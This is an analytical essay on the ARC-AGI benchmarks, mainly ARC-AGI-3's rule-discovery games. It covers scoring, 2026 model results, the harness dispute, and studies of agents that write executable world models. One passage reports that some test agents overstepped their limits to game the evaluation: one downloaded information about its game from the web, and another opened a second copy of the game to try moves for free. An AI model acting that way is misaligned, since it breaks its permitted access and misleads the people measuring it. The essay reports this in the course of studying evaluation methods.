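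Chollet does not count o3 as a refutation, because a system that reasons at length about a new problem is no longer a fixed curve. That is consistent with his argument, but it makes claim (c) narrower than it sounds. Scaling pretraining alone did not solve ARC-AGI, but scaling combined with test-time reasoning solved a large part of it, without anyone having to work out how people solve the puzzles.

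Chollet's proposals for how to build general AI did less well. In 2019 he recommended writing core knowledge directly into the system, and expected a solver to need a programming language that could express any puzzle's rule. The programs closest to this plan, Icecuber's and AlexNot, scored about 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 13 percent on ARC-AGI-2 respectively. The winners of 2024 and 2025 adapted neural networks that had learned most of their knowledge from data. This favours Sutton's view that machines should learn such concepts, though searching for explicit programs is still useful when a language model guides the search.

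Chollet also suggested that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with the earlier hope that chess programs would lead to general intelligence. The small networks give some reason for his caution, because they solved many of the puzzles without learning anything else. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore evidence that a system can infer rules about grids, but only weak evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job.

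ARC Prize has been replacing its tests as systems master them. In December 2024, Chollet said AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with interactive games. Faisal reports that a fourth test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

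## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 comes with a few examples of its hidden rule. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no examples or stated goal, so a player has to discover the rules and how to win by pressing keys and watching what happens. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from ARC Prize, lists exploring, building a model of the game, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it as the four abilities the games require. EMPA had a version of each ability, but only for games that could be described in its own language.

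### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so the fast reactions that help programs at Breakout give no advantage. In the game cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. The games have four-character codes because a descriptive name might reveal what to do.

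Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers again allowed only core knowledge, which here includes basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A language model therefore gets little help from having been trained on text about keys and doors.

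The designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the benchmark's other 134 games. They tested this by program length, much as Chollet measures information. Suppose two games each take a 100-line program to solve. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too similar. The designers also had software play at random for up to a million steps, which was not supposed to beat any level after the first. A random player can win the first level of one game, ls20, about once in 355 tries.

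Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and 55 are for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and differ from them. ARC Prize designed them this way because it suspected that models had been trained on puzzles very similar to the hidden ones in its earlier tests.

### How well people play

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this standard.

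According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. The completion rate is probably lower for the hidden games, which are harder.

### Counting moves

The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves an agent needs compared with people. Thinking between moves is free. In slightly simplified notation, the formulas in the technical report are:

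```
level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h/a]²

game score  = the smaller of
              (1×S1 + 2×S2 + ... + n×Sn) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
              (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

Here *a* is the number of moves the agent took and *h* is the human baseline. S1 is the score for level 1, and so on. An unfinished level scores zero. The game has *n* levels, of which the agent finished *k*. The overall score is the average over all games.

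In an invented example, five people finish the third level of a six-level game in 14, 20, 24, 31 and 52 moves. The baseline is the median, 24. An agent that needs 40 moves has an efficiency of 24/40, or 0.6, and squaring this gives a level score of 36 percent. If the agent scored 100 percent on level 1 and 64 percent on level 2 but never finished level 4, its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.36) / 21, or 16 percent. The second line of the formula limits the score of an agent that finishes three of the six levels to 6/21, or 29 percent, however few moves it makes.

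At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player, whose 20 moves would have given this agent only 25 percent for the level. ARC Prize switched to the median in April, after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice could put the lowest move count out of reach. It also raised the most an agent can earn on a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that one weak level need not spoil an otherwise excellent game. (The printed formula squares 1.15, which would allow 132 percent.)

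The median covers only people who finished the level, so the baseline is stricter than an average person's performance. The weighting is also severe, so an agent that beat only the first level of every six-level game, at human speed, would score just under 5 percent.

### Three ways to misunderstand a game

At launch the best commercial models scored far less than that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 percent. In a trial competition the previous summer, a small convolutional network from Tufa Labs had scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It learned which actions changed the screen and tried those, relying on chance to win.

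OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the models' reasoning in 160 recorded runs with a correct strategy that staff wrote for each public game. Coding agents made the comparisons, and staff checked the findings by hand.

The most common error was to notice what a key did without working out what it was for. ARC Prize calls this a true local effect within a false world model. In cd82, Opus identified by step 4 that one key turned the bucket, and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint. It never formed a plan to point the bucket the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

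The models also confused the games with others from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, and elsewhere the models tried to play Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Gick and Holyoak's readers, by contrast, failed to notice an analogy that would have helped them.

Finally, a model could win a level without learning how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves even though it wrongly assumed that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

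Opus tended to settle on one theory and act on it confidently even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but seldom committed to any. In the game ar25, it described the central mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize used a separate mode that drew out explanations to describe GPT-5.5's reasoning, because the model did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test. The test conditions may also have caused some of the drifting, as OpenAI found when it investigated its next model's low score.

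### From under 1 percent to 100

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | not stated |
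| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The earliest scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

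In July, GPT-5.6 Sol became the first verified frontier model to solve one of the games, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Two weeks later, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves with brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 40 grids, since a 64 by 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters to write out in full.

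OpenAI reran the public games with the settings it uses in its own products. With these settings, the model keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history gets too long, a summary replaces it (compaction). The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on these games.

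ARC Prize then adopted a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets each company's model use features of this kind. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both. The model can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
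| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent uses scores from two different harnesses. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

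By late November, several companies had models scoring close to 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent only with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's list puts scores from both harnesses in one column without labels, so readers could easily repeat the mistake that TNW describes.

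Skill at grid puzzles does not guarantee skill at these games. On the same list, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 and 2.55 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 and 72.44 percent. Different harnesses may explain part of the difference.

Smaller systems also improved. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56 percent on games its system had never encountered, without access to a commercial model. Frieder describes another entry that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Its agents test their guesses in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Their weights do not adapt to the test games, so they keep everything they learn about a game in those files or in the text the model is currently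 processing.

### Outside help or ordinary memory

ARC Prize originally wanted to exclude special harnesses from its official scores. It argued that a generally intelligent system should not need people to prepare it for a new task, and it had evidence that such preparation could mislead. A team at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. On a version of the game tr87, the harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On bp35, the model scored zero with or without it, so the harness evidently contained something that suited tr87 but did not help with bp35.

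A common harness also makes it easier to compare companies, and choosing what to remember is arguably part of the ability being tested. In the standard harness, the model receives everything it needs to solve the game and must decide what to put in its notes. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should succeed under these conditions. Even Astra at maximum effort fell well short of that standard.

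OpenAI answers that its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that every user of its products gets this feature. Without it, the model has to work out the game afresh on each move. The people in San Francisco had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

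That distinction is sensible because the Duke harness reflected people's experience with particular games, whereas a memory of the current game contains only what the model has observed and inferred. The Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer test for comparing models with people. The standard harness is still useful for testing how well a model can select and write down what matters, a skill people also need when a job is too long to remember in full.

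TNW emphasises that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than its best score without the adapter. The model must still have worked out the rules of the games, because a harness that only preserves and summarises information can't do that. It's more likely that keeping an adequate record of the game made long deliberation before each move unnecessary than that the harness contributed more to the score than the reasoning did, as TNW suggests. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

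### Astra's shorthand

Astra's notes in the standard harness were unusually compact. It made up a notation for each game, somewhere between algebra and computer code, in which numbers stand for colours or coordinates. ARC Prize gives these examples:

| Note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan: three changes, in order, to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 |
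| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The time, and the player's position, load and direction |

The first two notes come from s5i5, a game that 4 of 11 people completed. Other notes recorded how objects affected each other and which parts of a plan were unfinished. Astra also wrote programs that modelled the games when ARC Prize gave it a sandbox for running code.

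Both sides of the dispute can cite this as evidence. It is close to what advocates of explicit models say a machine needs, and it supports them better than EMPA does because nobody gave Astra a language for describing games. Astra learned to invent one through training, which is how Sutton thinks machines should acquire such things.

The notes are weaker evidence that Astra succeeded *because* it wrote rules down. The standard harness discards everything except what a model records, so any model that did well there would have had to write good notes. Astra's best results came with the adapter, where it could rely on reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. That reasoning may or may not resemble the shorthand.

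### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected machines to continue using more actions than people, because even a machine that could solve a game would need much more exploration. They now say this holds only for brute-force methods, and that a frontier model either fails to grasp a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person.

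This result undermines the critics' third premise, that trained networks use experience poorly, at least for learning after training. But a count of moves leaves out what a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's formula includes. Astra had far more training before its first game than any person could get in a lifetime.

The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

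In the spring, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. The score then rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in less than six months. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but does not call it AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was generally intelligent.

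Part of the improvement could come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize had warned that companies might generate many such games to train on. Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

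No comparable test of Astra settles this question. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so a model could not have succeeded by memorising the 25 public games. But AdA also learned new tasks within minutes after practising on a vast number of others from the same generator, and Astra may have benefited from similar practice on a broader range of tasks.

ARC Prize had said on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". The results do not refute this, because it is unclear how much of the improvement came from model size. GPT-5.6 Sol's public score nearly tripled when only its memory changed, not its weights. The later jump under the standard harness came from a new model, but ARC Prize's analysis does not separate the effect of the model's size from that of its training.

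### What the games leave out

Every ARC-AGI-3 game is deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One observation can establish a rule, and a plan that works in a correct model will work in the game. A nurse or a salesperson can do the right thing and still get a bad result, so they need many cases to tell a poor method from bad luck. The games have no problems like those Fong and his colleagues used to test how people apply the law of large numbers.

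Each game also has a definite goal, which the designers chose and the player has to discover. Moving up to the next level confirms that the player has reached it. Many jobs have no such signal, and some of the most valuable work is deciding which goal is worth pursuing. The small grid and few controls narrow the problem further. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test does not capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

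The planned ARC-AGI-4 is meant to address the second of these gaps. Case and Danger describe it as a test of "open-ended innovation". ARC Prize says it is studying how its next generation of tests could evaluate such innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build better AI systems. Scoring will be difficult because a task with no final level has no fixed point at which to stop counting moves, and the designers cannot write out the best answer beforehand.

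## Whether writing the rules down as a program helps an agent

GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game, but ARC Prize did not test it with other kinds of notes. In 2026, Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, ran a more direct test. He gave the same language models the same games and varied whether they had to maintain a program that simulated each game.

Rodionov calls such a program an executable world model. The idea is older than ARC-AGI-3. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, builds a Python model of its environment from experience, revises the model when its predictions are wrong, and plans with it. EMPA also planned with a written theory, but that theory was written in a language made for one family of video games. Python can express practically any rule of a computer game, so the designers no longer have to choose the right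 concepts beforehand, and the language model supplies concepts it learned in training.

### Act, write, replay, revise, plan

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a first agent from May of that year. It runs in Codex, OpenAI's tool for letting a language model write and run code, and works roughly as follows:

1. The agent plays some moves, and the software saves every board.
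2. It writes Python functions that reconstruct the starting position, predict the effect of each action and draw the resulting board.
3. A verifier replays the recorded moves through these functions and reports where a predicted board differs from the real one.
4. The agent corrects the functions and runs the verifier again. From time to time, a prompt asks it to replace special cases with general rules.
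5. A planner searches inside the program for moves that would finish the level, which costs no moves in the real game.
6. The agent carries out the plan one move at a time. If a board differs from the prediction, it stops and goes back to step 4.

In this invented example, a player starts with 10 units of energy, moves right three times and then left twice, and picks up a yellow object on the third move. The table shows the energy left after each move and what four candidate rules predict when each is run from the start.

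| Move | Real energy | Every move costs 1 | Every move costs 2 | Costs 2 if already carrying yellow, otherwise 1 | Left costs 2, right costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Right | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Right, picks up yellow | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 4. Left | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Left | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent starts with the rule that every move uses 1 unit, which fails at move 4. Because the last two moves used 2 units each, it might decide that every move uses 2, but replaying the record would show that this rule fails at move 1. The rule about yellow and the rule about direction both reproduce the whole record, so the agent has to try something new to tell them apart, such as moving right while carrying yellow. It will have 1 unit left if the yellow rule is correct and 2 if the direction rule is correct.

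With GPT-5.5, the first agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 percent. With GPT-5.4, it finished 8 and scored 41.29 percent. Rodionov had discarded some earlier runs because the agents could access information they were not supposed to have. One agent apparently downloaded material about its game from the web. Another seems to have opened a second copy of the game, which it could use as a perfect world model by trying out moves that didn't count.

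The agent combined a program, prompts to simplify it and checks against the record, so its score could not show which of them helped.

### Four versions of one agent

In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…?*, compared four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

- The text version keeps a description of the game's rules in ordinary language.
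- The executable version also keeps a simulator and a planner, organised however it likes.
- The simplified version also gets prompts between levels to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verified version must also reproduce every recorded board exactly, apart from animations, and starts with templates and verifier programs for doing so.

All four could run Python. Rodionov tried each with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, playing each public game once from a fresh start. The scores use ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency:

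| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The model and effort setting affected scores more than the version did. Moving to GPT-5.5 or to extra-high effort raised every version's score in every comparison. The average of the four versions rose from 34 percent in the weakest setting to 73 percent in the strongest, while the best and worst versions within a setting were 5 to 14 points apart. The text version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort beat every version in the three weaker settings.

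Having to maintain a simulator did not reliably help the agent. It raised the score by 4 points in one setting, made almost no difference in another, and lowered it by 8 and 3 points in two settings with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. In the text version, the agent could still write a short script whenever it needed one. Simplification then raised scores by 3 to 8 points in three settings but lowered them by 3 points in the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify.

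The verified version came first in all four settings. If the versions were equally good, there would be only about a 1 in 64 chance of one of them doing that, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because one bad playthrough can change the average a lot. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verified version scored 4.8 percent on the game r11l, while the text version scored 90.6. That game alone lowered the verified version's average by 3.4 points relative to the text version's, more than the overall gap of 2.3 points between them. In the same setting, the verified version also used more than three times as many tokens as the text version, weighted by price.

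Because Rodionov made the additions in a fixed order, he also did not test verification without simplification, or a text version with prompts to simplify its description. The verified version got both a ready-made structure for its program and a way to check it, and either could have helped.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a simulator

Rodionov then ran updated text and verified versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, again once on each public game:

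| Effort | Version | Score | Unfinished levels | Total moves | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Text | 92.3% | 5 | – | 32 |
| Extra high | Verified | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Maximum | Text | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Maximum | Verified | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the text version finished all 183 levels with 41 percent fewer moves than the human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov therefore answers no to the question in the paper's title, at least for this model on these games. The verified version still used fewer moves than the text version, and could finish every level at the lower effort setting.

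Rodionov required the text version to keep a model of the rules in prose, and it could test parts of that model with throwaway code. The experiment compares a maintained program with prose, so it is good evidence that a strong model doesn't need its rules in an exact, permanent form. The experiment did not include an agent with no written model of the rules.

Sol had scored at most 38.3 percent on the same public games in OpenAI's tests. Most of the gap between that and 96 percent must come from what Rodionov's two versions shared, such as files, Python and his prompts, though the effort settings may also have differed.

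GPT-5.5 and Sol were both released after the public games, so they might recognise a game from its board even though Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access. *Memento 3* (2026) points out, in discussing this work, that finishing the public games cannot by itself show how much a world model contributed.

### Schema

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from programs. Its harness, also called Schema, has the model write its rules as code and gives it tools for replaying the history, searching for plans and checking each move. In one example from the game ls20, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue. The harness then cancels the rest of the plan and tells the model which prediction failed.

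With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 percent on the public games and finished all 25. In Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, which also allows notes and code, the same model scored 58.7 percent and finished 14. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1 percent with Schema and 45.4 percent in Claude Code.

Part of this gap is probably due to a weak baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 96.7 percent with Schema and 62.3 percent in ordinary Codex. With Rodionov's text version, the same model scored 96.0 percent at the same effort, also in Codex. The two studies may have differed in move limits and other details, but careful prompts seem to help Sol about as much as Schema does, without requiring it to write a simulator.

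Zeng and colleagues' more useful test took Schema apart. They ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most moves, and removed one component at a time:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
| No check after each move | 52.4% |

Writing the rules as a program instead of prose raised the score by 14 points. Prose can't be run, so the prose version presumably also lost automatic replay and search. Without a check after each move, the agent with a program did worse than the one with prose. This fits Rodionov's finding that a simulator alone helped little. An agent that trusts a wrong program can keep acting on it for many moves. In ls20, the version without checks assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It made 42 more moves after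 the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

The other components prevented different mistakes. In ar25, a version that could not replay its history changed a rule to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. On a later level of ls20, the version without planning tools had a program that passed all 252 checks, but that version worked out its route by hand and took 233 moves, compared with 65 for the complete Schema.

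Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema outside ARC-AGI-3, on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. On the 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra with a basic harness won 11 at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With Schema it won 19, 20 and 21, respectively. The advantage shrank from eight games to two as the model reasoned for longer, partly because at maximum effort the basic harness already won nearly all the games. Writing and checking a program seems to partly substitute for longer reasoning.

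### A complete record instead of a simulator

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Duke University that lets the model decide whether to use a simulator. The harness adds only a log of every move and board to an ordinary coding agent, which can search the log with code. Its prompt is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for Rodionov's first agent, whose prompt requires a simulator.

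On the public games, with at most 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2 percent with the log and 24.0 percent without it. Rodionov's first agent scored 45.1 percent when Fox and colleagues recalculated its result under the same limit, but it used 5.8 times as many tokens. The log, a complete record of what happened, therefore gave most of the benefit of a compulsory simulator with much less computation.

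The log helped only when the agent could search it or analyze it with code. An agent that could read the log but do nothing else scored 23.1 percent, no better than one with ordinary tools and no log. Text search raised this to 27.2 percent, and Python to 38.3 percent. Writing and editing files added only 3 more points. Fox and colleagues also deleted the agent's own files after every turn, including any simulator it had saved, and the score hardly changed. The agent could rebuild what it needed from the log, and may still have had some of its earlier code in the recent conversation.

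Even so, agents often wrote simulators. In m0r0, a maze game in which the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote functions for the effect of each move, extended them as later levels added switches, and used them to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100 percent in all five runs, against an average of 34.2 percent without the log. In s5i5, Fable 5 replayed its recorded moves through its own simulator, compared the boards and revised a rule. Rodionov had spelled out this loop for his agent, but Fable 5 came up with it on its own.

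Fox and colleagues' repeated runs also show how much a single score depends on luck. When they kept GPT-5.5's best result out of five on each game, its score rose from 41.2 to 60.1 percent. Even the average over five runs had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so differences of one or two points between Rodionov's versions, each run once per game, mean very little. Schema scored 99.0 percent in its first published result, which kept the better of up to two attempts per game. Under the same rule, PRO-LONG with Fable 5 scored 97.4 percent at less than a third of the cost.

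### When checking costs too much

These agents used large commercial models and could spend hours on a game. Entrants in the offline competition have to run an open model on one graphics processor and finish all the hidden games in nine hours, so every check leaves less time for playing.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied one such agent, built on a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In 100 recorded games, the agent wrote 9,170 different programs. Only 145 contained a function for predicting the game's next state, and only six of those compared the predictions with what happened.

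On one level of ls20, a replay would have caught a mistaken rule. The agent printed 17 measurements of the bar that shows how many moves are left. Eight suggested that each move used up four cells, and three contradicted this. The agent built the four-cell rule into its route planner anyway. The planner predicted that eight cells would remain after 45 moves, but the game ended at move 22.

Aioanei and colleagues therefore trained the model to check its rules, using 736 of its own replies rewritten to include a check. After training, the model tested its rule against the record in 82 percent of the replies where it wrote one, up from 18 percent. But on 30 games kept out of training, with the same time limit, the number of levels it completed fell from 141 to 55. Its typical reply had become more than three times as long. Each model played each game only once, and the training changed other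 habits too, so checking may not have caused the whole decline. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when checking was worth the time.

The same team measured how often a failed agent would have recovered unaided. They restored four failed games to an earlier point and let the original model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. If someone had tried a new tool once from one of those points and it had succeeded, the model would have had about an even chance of succeeding without it.

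The team's competition entry scored 34.38 percent in the best of nine runs. Another offline agent, SARBLOH, whose designers gave it a structured way of perceiving objects based on core knowledge, scored 16.53, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Frieder's agent, which has files of confirmed and rejected rules, scored 75.56 percent under the same limits. This is some evidence that explicit, tested rules can help even under those limits, but the entries differ in too many ways to attribute the higher score to the files.

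### Rules imposed by designers and rules the model chooses to write

None of these designers told the agent how any particular game works. Rodionov's templates and Schema's tools direct the agent to state the rules exactly, test them, and plan with them. EMPA had much more built-in knowledge.

Requiring agents to work this way has helped only modestly compared with using a better model, as Sutton would predict. Across Rodionov's six comparisons, the verified version led the text version by about 2 to 13 points, and the lead did not shrink steadily as the models improved. Tufa Labs, which won the competition's first milestone prize with an agent that can write any Python code, found that hand-made tools hurt its model's performance. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model an image of the board.

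A simulator is better evidence for explicit rules when the model chose to write it, because the model had other options. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, Astra built its own tools for each game without being told to, including programs to read the board, model the rules and search for plans. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what it observed, which the small Qwen model hardly ever did. Astra had more computation and a different harness, so training may not explain the whole difference between the two models.

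Astra's choice to write a program does not mean it needed one. It scored 99.9 percent on the hidden games with the Provider Adapter, which did not give it PRO-LONG's coding tools. If it used a model of the rules there, that model stayed in its hidden reasoning, where nobody could test it against the record.

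## Whether right answers rest on the right rule

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show which rules the model had worked out, because ARC Prize could not read its reasoning. A system can also answer correctly through a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in familiar cases but fails elsewhere. KataGo had a faulty way of counting liberties, which hardly ever made it lose a game until researchers trained an attacker to exploit it.

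Researchers have three ways to find out how a system reached a right answer. They can ask it to state its rule, look inside the network, or teach it something new and see what assumptions its answers reflect.

### Asking for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each one. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 that resemble those in ARC-AGI-1 but are simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. The models received the grids once as text, with a code number for each colour, and once as images. They could also run Python.

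The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into those the designers had intended, those that fitted the examples in another way, and those that did not fit them at all. They compared these with rules that people had written in an earlier study after solving the puzzles. The last four rows of the table break down the correct answers from people, who saw the puzzles as images, and from the models, which received them as text.

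| | People | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from images | 73% | 29% | 7% | 6% |
| Correct answers from text | – | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Correct, with the intended rule | 74% | 73% | 80% | 72% |
| Correct, with another rule that fits the examples | 3% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| Correct, with a wrong rule | 4% | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Correct, with no clear rule | 19% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

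In one puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest code number. This gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule could fail if someone recoloured the grid. In another puzzle, about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by how thinly its colour was spread.

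Between 19 and 28 percent of the models' correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. This difference is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were shortcuts, people would have done no better than the models. People also never received the grids as code numbers, and might have used similar shortcuts if they had.

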